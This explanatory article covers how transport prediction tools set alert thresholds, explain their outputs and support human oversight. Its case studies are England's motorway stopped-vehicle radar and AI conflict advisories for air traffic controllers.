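# What different transport users need from machine-learning prediction tools: explanations, alert thresholds and human oversight

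## Transport prediction tools and the people who depend on them

Road authorities, bus companies, air traffic services and vehicle makers run software that makes predictions about traffic to help people decide what to do. Much of it uses machine learning, which means the software derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Some of these decision-support tools detect objects, such as a stopped car in radar or camera data. Others forecast when a bus will reach a stop or how long a crash will block a lane, and others recommend a speed limit, a route or a change of course.

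Engineers began developing algorithms for automatic incident detection in the 1970s, according to *Road Network Operations & Intelligent Transport Systems*, a practitioners' guide from the World Road Association (PIARC). In the usual arrangement, described in PIARC's *Automatic Incident Detection (AID)*, detectors along the road measure speed, flow and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector). A computer continuously checks the readings for queues and incidents and alerts an operator in a control centre.

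Operators act on a prediction tool's output, as do drivers who brake at a warning and passengers who decide to walk instead of waiting. Other people are the subject of the output and may never see it, such as a motorist in a photograph that a camera system has flagged or a wheelchair user whom a crossing sensor should have detected. The tool's supplier and the authority that runs it usually have to answer for the result when auditors or accident investigators ask questions. These groups can have conflicting needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors look for formality and accountability, which may conflict with the simplicity that end-users want.

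### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a tool checks each stretch of a motorway once a minute, and one check in 1,000 coincides with an incident. Software that never raises an alert would be 99.9% accurate but useless. Ordinary training methods tend to produce this behaviour. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) explains that most traditional classifiers will probably label everything negative when only 1% of cases in the data are positive. It adds that this is often the right answer if the goal is accuracy. However, accuracy counts a missed crash and an unnecessary look at a camera as equal errors.

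Now take a tool that does raise alerts. The counts below are invented, with the same rate of one incident in 1,000.

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| No alert | 20 | 99,660 | 99,680 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The tool is right in 99,740 cases, so its accuracy is 99.74%, lower than that of the software that never alerts. It reports 80 of the 100 real events, a detection rate of 80%. Of its 320 alerts, 240 do not correspond to a real event, a false discovery rate of 75%.

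Readers of product sheets need to watch the second of these figures, because incident detection has a similar-sounding measure with a different denominator. PIARC's guide defines the false-alarm rate as false detections divided by all observations. Here that gives 240 out of 100,000, or 0.24%. A supplier can print 0.24% and an operator can complain that three alerts in four are wrong, and both are describing the same table. (Even on its own definition, PIARC blames relatively high false-alarm rates for the mixed success of these algorithms.)

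The false discovery rate also depends on how rare the event is. On a quieter road with a tenth as many incidents, the same tool with the same sensitivity catches 8 of 10 incidents and still raises about 240 false alerts, so roughly 97% of its alerts are false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about warnings inside cars. Because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate may produce mostly false alarms. A tool's detection rate and false discovery rate on one road are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another until somebody compares how often incidents happen on each.

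A table of counts doesn't show how quickly an incident was detected, because an alert after ten seconds and an alert after ten minutes are both counted in the top left cell. The *Working document of user needs and user requirements for incident detection systems* from CEDR, the organisation of European road directors, lists detection time and location precision alongside the detection and false alarm rates, and reports that tunnels require detection in under a minute.

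Many tools attach a probability to their output. A tool is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% chance turn out to be incidents. In the table, 80 of 320 alerts were real, so the tool would be calibrated over that group if it had given those alerts an average probability of 25%. An average of 90% would be badly overconfident, even though the detection rate and false discovery rate would be the same.

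Forecasts of a quantity, such as minutes until arrival, need a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Instead of forecasting that a bus will arrive in 8 minutes, a tool might give a 90% probability that it will arrive in 6 to 13 minutes. Over 1,000 such forecasts, about 900 buses should arrive within their ranges, so counting arrivals shows whether the stated probability is accurate. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 60 minutes would contain nearly every arrival but help nobody at the stop.

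### Where to set the alert threshold

Somebody has to choose the probability above which a tool raises an alert. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard treatment, which starts from the costs of the two possible errors. C_false is the cost of a false alert, C_miss is the cost of a missed event, and p is the probability that the event is real. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that p is calibrated.

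If the tool alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives C_false ≤ p × (C_false + C_miss), and so the tool should alert whenever p reaches

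p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The costs need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. The assumption about correct decisions doesn't restrict the result much either, because Ling and Sheng show that subtracting the cost of each correct decision from the cost of the matching error leads to the same choices. If sending a patrol to a real breakdown costs something, C_miss becomes the harm from missing the breakdown minus the cost of the patrol.

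People who receive the same forecast can need different alert thresholds. Suppose the forecast is the probability that an incident will block a lane in the next 15 minutes, and again use illustrative ratios to compare missed incidents with false alerts. A control-room operator can check a camera in seconds, while a missed blockage might lead to a second crash. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alert, the operator's threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. A false alert is worse for a bus controller, who may send out a spare vehicle for nothing. If a miss is only four times as bad as that, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. For a freight planner, an unnecessary detour may be as bad as sitting in the queue, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

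If the forecast is 10% and a false alert counts as one unit of loss for each person, sending an alert has an expected loss of 0.9 units for all three. The expected loss from staying silent is 5 units for the operator, 0.4 for the bus controller and 0.1 for the freight planner, so only the operator should get the alert. No common threshold serves all three at every forecast value. Elkan observes that standard learning algorithms, which aim at accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. That threshold suits the planner, but the operator would get no alert about an incident with a 45% chance of happening.

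A low threshold can produce more false alerts than buyers expect. When the operator's tool alerts at a probability of 0.02, about 98% of alerts at that level will be false, yet the stated costs still justify raising them. A high false discovery rate therefore does not prove that a tool is badly adjusted. But the formula assigns the same cost to every false alert, while people respond differently to the fiftieth than to the first. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a cry-wolf effect, in which operators who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the automation. It cites earlier work suggesting that a person with an alarm outperforms a person alone only while the false-alarm rate stays fairly low. Where this effect occurs, as it may in a busy motorway control room, the cost of a false alert should include the later true alerts that nobody answers, and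 the threshold should be higher.

To set the cost ratio, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) suggests asking how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. In its worked example, bankruptcy prediction, one published estimate is about 35 and another ranges from 10 to 50. Under the formula, that range gives thresholds from 0.09 down to 0.02, a wide spread for a single profession. If nobody can name a ratio, people can rank a few sample results from better to worse, which narrows the possible values. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends asking domain experts for plausible bounds, and warns against using a model's own scores in place of a judgement about harm. The warning is relevant to transport because the person harmed by a false negative, such as someone in a stationary car, is often not the person who spends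 time on false alerts.

The probability p must also be correct, which is again difficult when incidents are rare. For this reason, developers sometimes train a tool on a sample in which half the cases are incidents. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that incidents and non-incidents look the same in both populations. A score of 0.9 from the balanced sample has odds of 9 to 1. On a road where one case in 1,000 is an incident, the odds fall to about 9 to 999, a probability of roughly 0.009, which is below even the operator's threshold of 0.02.

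*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, notes that a tool can be calibrated at the threshold its makers tuned it for and wildly unreliable at others. A forecast shared by the operator, the bus controller and the planner has to be reliable near their respective thresholds of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, and testing it only at 0.5 would not show whether it is reliable at the other two. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) cautions that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when probabilities are overconfident. It proposes letting the tool abstain and pass uncertain cases to a person, which helps only if that person has time and other evidence to use.

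### Kinds of explanation

Anyone who receives an alert has to decide whether to believe it, and an explanation may help. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) describes a fragmented field in which many researchers complain that there is no formal framework. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) offer a workable definition in *In Terms of Explainability*: an explanation is information that helps a member of some target group understand a particular thing, in a given context and for a given goal. They later add that the information must be provably correct and the gain in understanding measurable. Few explanations of a machine-learning model would meet that standard today, but it sensibly places the burden of proof on whoever provides the explanation.

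The most familiar technique is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For a stopped-vehicle alert, it might assign most of the weight to a sudden drop in speed and a little to the time of day. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the tool's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides among the inputs the difference between this prediction and the average one. These weights describe how the model uses its inputs, so a large weight for rain in a delay forecast does not show that rain is causing the delay. The explanation is often an approximation, so its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, also matters.

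A contrastive explanation tells the user why the tool gave one output and not a particular alternative, such as why a sign shows 40 miles per hour when the road looks clear enough for 60. An example-based explanation points to a similar past case, such as an earlier crash at the same junction that took 50 minutes to clear. A plain statement of limits, for instance that a camera system works poorly in fog, doesn't explain any single output, but people ask for it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of doctors who consistently wanted to know an AI tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them.

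Research on explanations has not focused on the kind that people find clearest. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, report a user study on self-driving vehicles in which contrastive ("why not") explanations improved participants' understanding the most. Yet *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists 20 works in its table of explanation methods and marks only two as contrastive, both from Omeiza's own group. A study that measures only whether people understand an explanation also doesn't show whether it helps them make better decisions.

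### Kinds of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop a tool. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The arrangements differ mainly in when a person gets involved. Someone may have to approve each action before it takes effect, as when an official confirms a camera-detected offence before a fine is sent. Alternatively, the tool may act by itself while a person supervises and intervenes if something looks wrong, or people may review its decisions afterwards, individually or in samples.

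Requiring approval guards against false alerts but not missed incidents. In the table above, a careful operator could reject all 240 false alerts and still not know about the 20 missed incidents, because the tool shows nothing to approve when it misses one. A supervisor can catch a miss if they have an independent view of the road. Later review can uncover both kinds of error and lead to a better threshold, but it comes too late to help anyone who was in the stationary car. All three arrangements are open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

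Driving automation shows why supervision is hard. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts it into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe the driver at Levels 2 and 3 as a supervisor who monitors the system and steps in when necessary. They suggest that the need for explanations may peak at these levels, where the driver is responsible but has less to do. They also note that drivers who place high trust in the automation may pay less attention to supervising it.

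### Sorting the users

Designers who want to fit thresholds, explanations and oversight to people need to group them, most obviously by role. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues sort everyone concerned with a self-driving vehicle into three classes. Class A contains end-users and the rest of society: passengers, drivers who may take over, pedestrians (including wheelchair users and others with reduced mobility) and other people on the road. Class B contains developers and technicians. Class C contains regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The survey illustrates Class C's needs with a case from the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road, and there are no witnesses. Investigators would depend on the vehicle's record of what it observed and which rules it acted on.

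Suresh and colleagues argue that grouping users by role confuses what people know with what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, and an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having the same training. The researchers also object to a single scale from novice to expert, because it ignores what people learn from living with a problem. Their framework describes people's knowledge separately from their needs.

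"Beyond Expertise and Roles" describes people who use machine learning by their knowledge and their needs. It distinguishes formal knowledge (theory), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience), each of which can concern machine learning, the field that the data describe, or the wider social and physical setting. It sorts needs into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding and trust. Below them are seven more immediate objectives, including acting on an output, justifying an action to somebody else, and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of concrete tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. To test whether the scheme could describe existing work, the paper used it to code 58 papers.

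A wheelchair user may know nothing about neural networks but a great deal about which dropped kerbs are usable, and labelling them a "non-expert" ignores that knowledge. Even within the same role, a person may need different explanations at different times. A control-room operator needs one explanation when deciding whether to act on an alert at three in the morning, and another when justifying to an inquiry a week later why they ignored it.

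An invented case from Leue and colleagues also suggests that users in the same class can have different needs. One traffic management system serves Alice, a passenger in an autonomous car, and Bob, who is driving an emergency vehicle to hospital. The system tells Alice, without being asked, that roadworks have made another route faster. Bob asks for help at a junction he cannot see clearly, and the system sends a route to his navigation system, with live images so that he can verify it. Omeiza's scheme would place both in Class A. Because the case is invented, it shows that needs could differ in this way, but not how often they do.

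Classifying users by role is still the better way to notice who has been left out, because anyone can count roles. Classifying them by knowledge and goals is more useful for designing explanations. Neither scheme covers how a missed or false alert affects the person concerned, so setting an alert threshold requires a separate inquiry.

In one review, most papers on explanations in autonomous driving were aimed at technical readers or people inside the vehicle. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work from 2018 to 2023, found 169 papers and kept 135. Only 67 named the intended audience, and the reviewers judged that the rest were evidently for technical readers who wanted to explain a model's behaviour. Of the 67, 32 were for drivers, 8 for passengers and 7 for both, so 47 were for people inside the vehicle. Another 16 were for pedestrians and 4 for other vehicles. The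 tally has no separate entry for cyclists or wheelchair users.

A keyword search of this kind will miss papers, and the review covers only self-driving vehicles, so its proportions may not apply to control rooms or bus stops. It also covers nothing after 2023. Still, half of the papers did not specify who the explanations were for, and Tekkesinoglu and colleagues found no study that had fed recipients' observations back into the explanations.

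## Stopped-vehicle alerts in English motorway control rooms

On England's all lane running motorways, the hard shoulder has become an ordinary traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in front of moving traffic. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, uses radar to find stopped vehicles. By September 2022 it had the equipment on every existing all lane running motorway. The Office of Rail and Road, which monitors National Highways for the government, published the first national test results in its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022). It has published new results in each assessment since.

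These documents describe radar detection, which does not necessarily use machine learning. The threshold problem is still the same, because someone has to decide when a radar track counts as a stopped vehicle.

### From the radar to the patrol

The radar tracks vehicles and sends an alert when one stops in a live lane or an emergency area. A traffic management system displays the alert to an operator in a regional control room, who points a roadside camera at the location and classifies what it shows. If a vehicle is blocking a lane, the operator closes the lane by lighting a red X on the overhead signals and sends a traffic officer patrol. On stretches where safe stopping places are more than a mile apart, patrols had a target of arriving within 10 minutes on average, and in September 2022 they averaged 9 minutes 49 seconds.

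When an alert concerns a live lane, the system automatically sets "Report of obstruction" on signs upstream without waiting for an operator, so one threshold serves both operators and drivers. An operator can check a false alert on camera, but drivers can't, and those who find a clear road may pay less attention to the next sign. Under the threshold formula, the signs could have a separate threshold. The argument for sharing one is that drivers are warned before an operator has checked the alert. National Highways wants operators to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds, and a car at 70 miles per hour covers about a mile and three-quarters in that time.

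Each alert is categorised as either live lane or emergency area. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, mentions no probability or reason in its description of the alerts. Operators can instead check a camera, which gives them evidence independent of the radar and is probably more useful for their decision than an explanation of how the radar works. The regulator's staff visited a control room for its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) and saw that turning a camera typically took only a few seconds.

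This kind of human oversight depends on working cameras. In 2022, operators in the West Midlands told the Office of Rail and Road that repairs were slow and that the controls for moving and zooming the cameras lagged on their new system. On 2 April 2025, an unplanned outage initially affected every camera on the network outside two tunnels, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). The outage lasted three and a half hours, during which National Highways reduced speeds and sent out patrols.

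If the radar misses a vehicle, a separate system called MIDAS, which measures traffic speed and flow, may detect the queue behind it. But queues are less likely to form in light traffic. National Highways' predecessor first looked for a detection system because of an increased risk from stopped vehicles outside peak hours.

### The targets and the first results

National Highways set three main targets. The radar should detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, fewer than 15% of its alerts should be false, and the average time from a vehicle stopping to an alert should be no more than 20 seconds. The company told the Office of Rail and Road that these figures partly reflected what the technology could do at the time. The targets also involved trade-offs, since a higher detection rate would require a longer detection time.

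In February 2022 National Highways estimated that a system meeting the targets would reduce the risk associated with a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%. The Office of Rail and Road later reported that the estimated reduction was 53.1% with a detection rate of 85%. By these estimates, detecting five more vehicles in every hundred makes little difference to the overall risk, although it may matter a great deal to the people in those vehicles.

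Staff test the radar by reviewing 24 hours of camera footage from each scheme (a stretch of motorway converted as one project) and comparing the vehicles that stopped with the alerts the radar sent. The first tests covered 17 schemes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Region, 2022 | Detection rate | False alerts | Average time | Alerts per stopped vehicle | Of which false |
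|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 78.3% | 67.2% | 43.1 s | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| North West | 74.0% | 71.1% | 15.7 s | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Midlands | 59.6% | 83.5% | 56.5 s | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| South East | 73.4% | 63.8% | 45.7 s | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Yorkshire and North East | 79.6% | 70.2% | 64.8 s | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| National | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 s | 2.7 | 2.0 |

No region met the targets for detection or false alerts, and only the North West met the target for time. The other four regions averaged between 43 and 65 seconds.

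The calculation of an operator's load assumes that each detected vehicle gives one alert. Out of 100 stopped vehicles, a detection rate of 67.5% then gives 67.5 true alerts. If 75% of all alerts are false, the true ones are a quarter of the total, which must be 270. In general,

alerts per stopped vehicle = detection rate / (1 − false discovery rate).

That comes to 2.7 alerts for each stopped vehicle, about two of them false. A system that exactly met the targets would produce 0.94 alerts, 0.14 of them false, so operators were getting roughly 14 times as many false alerts as the targets implied.

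The Midlands had the most false alerts and the most missed vehicles. Changing a threshold normally improves one of these figures and worsens the other. The region's equipment or software is probably poor at telling stopped vehicles from other traffic, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

National Highways told the regulator that its testers had counted an alert as false even if a vehicle had really stopped, as long as it needed no help, for instance because it soon drove off or was standing in a queue. Operators still have to check the cameras after such an alert, even though they then have nothing to do. The system was supposed to suppress alerts when traffic slowed to 40 miles per hour, but the regulator suspected that this feature could work better. The company also described short bursts of alerts, known as "mirroring", that could number in the hundreds and overwhelm operators.

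Between April and August 2022, operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against a requirement of 95%. The Office of Rail and Road considered this less critical than the radar's performance because it did not directly affect the safety improvements that the service delivers. This reasoning holds for the automatic signs, but an operator has to act before a red X is set or a patrol is sent, so slow classification leaves the lane open for longer.

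### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The Office of Rail and Road warned that so many false alerts could reduce operators' and drivers' confidence and lead to real alerts being missed. It did not measure whether this happened. Psychologists have studied the question in laboratories, mostly with tasks much simpler than running a motorway.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, separates two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking its silence as a sign that all is well. For example, an operator complies by turning a camera towards every alert, and relies on the radar by getting on with other work while there are no alerts. False alerts would probably weaken compliance, and missed events would probably weaken reliance.

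*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them. In 2022 about 25% of the radar's alerts were true. If operators had behaved like the students and picked alerts at random, they would have responded to a quarter of the 67.5% of stopped vehicles that the radar detected, or about 17% of all stopped vehicles. This is a worst case, because operators must classify alerts and have cameras to help them.

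False alarms may also affect reliance. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and overall performance was worse. Operators in a control room with a noisy radar might therefore respond less readily to alerts and also spend more time checking the road when there are none.

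Wickens and Dixon (2007) proposed a minimum reliability for diagnostic aids in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They collected 35 data points from 20 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one. A line fitted to the results showed that performance rose with the aid's reliability, and that below about 70% reliability people did worse with the aid than without it. The relationship was stronger when people had a heavy workload.

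This finding is hard to apply to a motorway, although it is sometimes treated as a general rule that an alarm must be at least 70% reliable. In an experiment where faults are common, reliability can simply mean the share of trials in which the aid was right. For the radar in 2022, it could mean the detection rate of 67.5% or the 25% of alerts that were true, both below 70%. Counting every minute in which nothing stopped and nothing sounded as a correct result would give an accuracy close to 100%. A road authority cannot use the 70% rule to decide whether to switch off its radar unless everyone agrees which of these figures to compare with it.

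The fitted line also averages over different tasks, so 70% is where the average benefit reaches zero, and the figure for a particular job may differ. It depends largely on how well people do without the aid. A student watching a few gauges can do well unaided, but a control-room operator cannot watch every camera on hundreds of miles of road. Even a poor detector could help the operator, provided its false alerts did not take up too much time.

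The strongest reason to doubt the floor here is that operators can check alerts. *Decision-making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When no more than half of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most left a significant number unanswered. Letting participants check whether an alarm was valid reduced this effect dramatically, although the workload of checking still made a difference. A camera that turns in seconds should therefore protect operators from much of the cry-wolf effect. It would protect them less during a burst of hundreds of alerts, and it would not protect drivers looking at a sign.

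### The software fix and the new test

In the first half of 2023, National Highways changed the radar's software to improve detection and to filter out repeated alerts from vehicles stopping in queues. It tried the changes on three pilot schemes and finished installing them elsewhere on 14 June. Tests on 21 schemes between June and October gave a national detection rate of 89%, a false discovery rate of 6% and an average detection time of 12.2 seconds.

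The company had also changed the test. The new method left out alerts from beyond the radar's defined coverage area and "unverified" alerts, which testers could not fully check against the footage. If a camera was pointing elsewhere when a car stopped, testers could not tell how long detection had taken, so they excluded the case even if the camera later showed the car. In *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, the regulator's chief executive had already advised caution about the pilot results, noting that they came from only three sites and that the new method affected comparisons with 2022 (Larkinson, 2023).

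When the Office of Rail and Road asked for proof that the software had caused the improvement, National Highways applied both test methods to pilot-scheme data from before and after the change. Detection, false alerts and time all improved under both methods. The trade publication Highways Magazine pointed out that the regulator's report left out these figures. The regulator's staff also saw far fewer false alerts in a control room than they had a year earlier. The software very probably helped, but nobody outside the two organisations can say how much of the fall from 75% to 6% it caused.

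The Office of Rail and Road also initially misreported how much data the new method excluded. It said that 85% of alerts were unverified, leaving 564 out of 3,850. However, 564 was the number of stopped vehicles that testers saw on camera, including 62 that the radar missed and that therefore produced no alert. The office's next report, *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in March 2025, corrected this mistake, according to Highways Magazine. The assessment gave the unverified share as 67% for five of the schemes tested in 2023 and 62% for the 12 tested in 2024.

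Leaving out so many alerts does not seem to have inflated the detection rate. National Highways reviewed the unverified footage from 2024 and found 73 stopped vehicles for which it could establish whether the radar had sent an alert. The radar had detected 69 of them, or 95%, compared with 86% in the verified data. The 95% figure may be too high, because operators turn their cameras in response to alerts, so a vehicle that the radar missed is less likely to appear in the footage.

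The false discovery rate is much less certain. The 12 schemes produced 2,180 alerts in 2024. Testers verified 828 of them and found that 49 of those were false. They linked another 378 to a real stop, which leaves 974 unresolved. The false discovery rate over all alerts could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if all the unresolved alerts were genuine, to 47%, if all were false. The upper figure is unlikely, because many drivers leave before a camera reaches them. On the M20, more than half of verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds. The published 6% covers only the alerts that testers could check, but operators have to deal with all alerts.

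Taken at face value, the 2023 figures imply much less work for control room operators. A detection rate of 89% and a false discovery rate of 6% give 0.95 alerts per stopped vehicle, including 0.06 false alerts. The equivalent figures for 2022 were 2.7 alerts, including two false ones. Part of the difference comes from the new test method.

The assumption of one alert per detected vehicle also needs checking, because in the 2023 tests the radar detected 502 vehicles but sent 1,299 notifications, or 2.3 for every vehicle that stopped. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the system shows an operator only one notification when there are several for the same location. This keeps the screen manageable but changes how the 6% should be interpreted, since that figure is the share of notifications that were false.

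If each of the 78 false notifications came from a separate place, operators would see 502 true alerts and 78 false ones, a false discovery rate of 13%, just within the 15% limit. In the Midlands, the same calculation gives 43 false alerts out of 243, or 18%. The rates would be lower if some of the false notifications were also duplicates. A fair test of operators' workload would count the alerts that appear on their screens.

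The load also varies widely from day to day, which an average doesn't show. On 7 July 2023 the radar in the West Midlands sent 760 notifications in 24 hours, about one every two minutes. Six days later it sent 272.

### Failing roads within a passing average

National Highways applies its targets to the country as a whole. The radar has met them every year since the software change, but not every individual scheme has.

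| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes tested | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped vehicles in the test | 564 | 476 | 926 |
| National detection rate | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| National false discovery rate | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Schemes below 80% detection | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Stopped vehicles detected within 20 s | 82% | 78% | 75% |

The Office of Rail and Road published only regional and national results for 2023. Highways Magazine obtained the figures for each scheme and found that five of the 21 had missed the detection target. On one stretch of the M1 in Yorkshire, the radar had detected 10 vehicles out of 15. The regulator has included a scheme-by-scheme annex in its reports since then. (Readers of the latest one should be careful with a column headed "Alerts not related to an event", which actually counts the alerts that were related to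 one.)

A scheme can fail with little effect on the national detection rate, because each road contributes only a small part of the total. In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 85%. One scheme, on the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, detected 22 of 29. If it had missed all 29, the national rate would still have been 82.5%. If a second scheme, on the M6 between junctions 10a and 13, had also missed every stopped vehicle, drivers on both stretches would have had no radar protection, but the national rate would still have passed, at 80.1%.

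The last row of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows another way an average can mislead. The Office of Rail and Road reported that in 2025 the radar detected 88% of vehicles within 20 seconds, but that figure excludes vehicles the radar missed. As a share of all stopped vehicles, it is about 75%, so about one in four had not triggered an alert after 20 seconds. Highways Magazine had made the same objection to the 2023 figure, and the regulator confirmed that the figure left out missed vehicles. The decline from 82% to 75% may partly reflect the different roads tested each year.

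In its March 2026 report, the Office of Rail and Road counted 13 missed targets among the 75 results from 25 schemes: six for detection, two for false alerts and five for detection time. It said that all 13 were close to target, which made it confident that the wider system had no underlying problem. But its annex shows that the average detection time between junctions 32 and 35a of the M1 was 47.5 seconds, more than twice the limit. The radar there detected ten of 13 vehicles within 20 seconds, so the other three must have taken at least 139 seconds on average.

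The regulator is right to warn that results from single schemes rest on small samples. In a test with 29 stopped vehicles, a scheme with a true detection rate of 80% would still score 76% or less about a third of the time. The M1 scheme between junctions 13 and 16 is more worrying because it missed the target in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 and 2025 combined, its radar detected 40 of 55 vehicles, or 73%. A scheme with a true rate of 80% would do that badly about one time in eight, and with this many schemes one would expect a few to do so by chance. National Highways blamed the first two failures on separate equipment faults, which it said it had fixed. It has since set up a working group and planned closer monitoring of schemes that miss a target.

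Longer tests would show which schemes have a real problem. At 29 stops a day, two weeks of footage would include about 400 stops, enough to estimate a scheme's detection rate to within about four percentage points. Reviewing that much video by hand would be slow, so National Highways has been testing AI software that finds stopped vehicles in camera footage. The company told the Office of Rail and Road in 2023 that early results were comparable with those of manual review and that it hoped to use the software in tests by June 2024. In 2025 it was still investigating how video analysis could extend the tests beyond 24 hours.

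## Conflict advisories for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for aircraft cruising under radar control. If two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, they are in conflict, and the controller usually tells at least one pilot to turn, climb or descend. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) reports that the system in current use shows controllers which aircraft are in conflict but doesn't suggest a solution. Researchers have built decision-support tools that also propose an instruction, such as a 15-degree right turn, which the controller can accept, alter or reject.

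Controllers judge a proposed turn by comparing it with the solution they would have chosen themselves, because no camera can show them whether it is right, as one can show a motorway operator whether a vehicle has stopped. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a project summary on the European Commission's CORDIS website, cites earlier findings that advisory systems can increase workload for this reason. Designers also have to decide how early the tool should give advice and how much separation between aircraft it should aim for, and a controller may dislike either choice even when the advice is safe.

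In a March 2024 concept paper giving guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes operational explainability, for the people who use a tool, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) describe this distinction in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (ATCOs are air traffic controllers). Under EASA's definition, explanations should give understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the tool produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The definition doesn't specify how much detail is appropriate for a controller with a conflict a few minutes away.

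### Advice in the controller's own style

The EU-funded project MAHALO tested two ways of making advice easier to accept. One was to make the advice resemble what the controller would have done anyway, and the other was to show more of the reasoning behind it on screen. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They discarded faulty data from two controllers, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

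Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each run. The proposal came from one of three models. The personal model imitated the individual controller, and the group model imitated the controllers as a group. The optimised model was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from the flight path as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits.

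The display also came in three versions. The plainest drew a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram with the conflicting headings marked in red, and the third added a written explanation that included the target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, which made 18 runs.

How closely the advice matched the controller had significant main effects, meaning effects averaged over the three displays. However, they went in different directions:

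| Site and scenario | Advice with higher agreement ratings | Advice with lower agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Optimised |

Controllers' corrections followed a similar pattern. In Italy's scenario A, they changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. In Sweden's scenario B, they made larger changes to the optimised advice than to either of the other two types. The Italian optimised model gave its advice early and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles, while the Swedish one waited longer and aimed for about 10.5.

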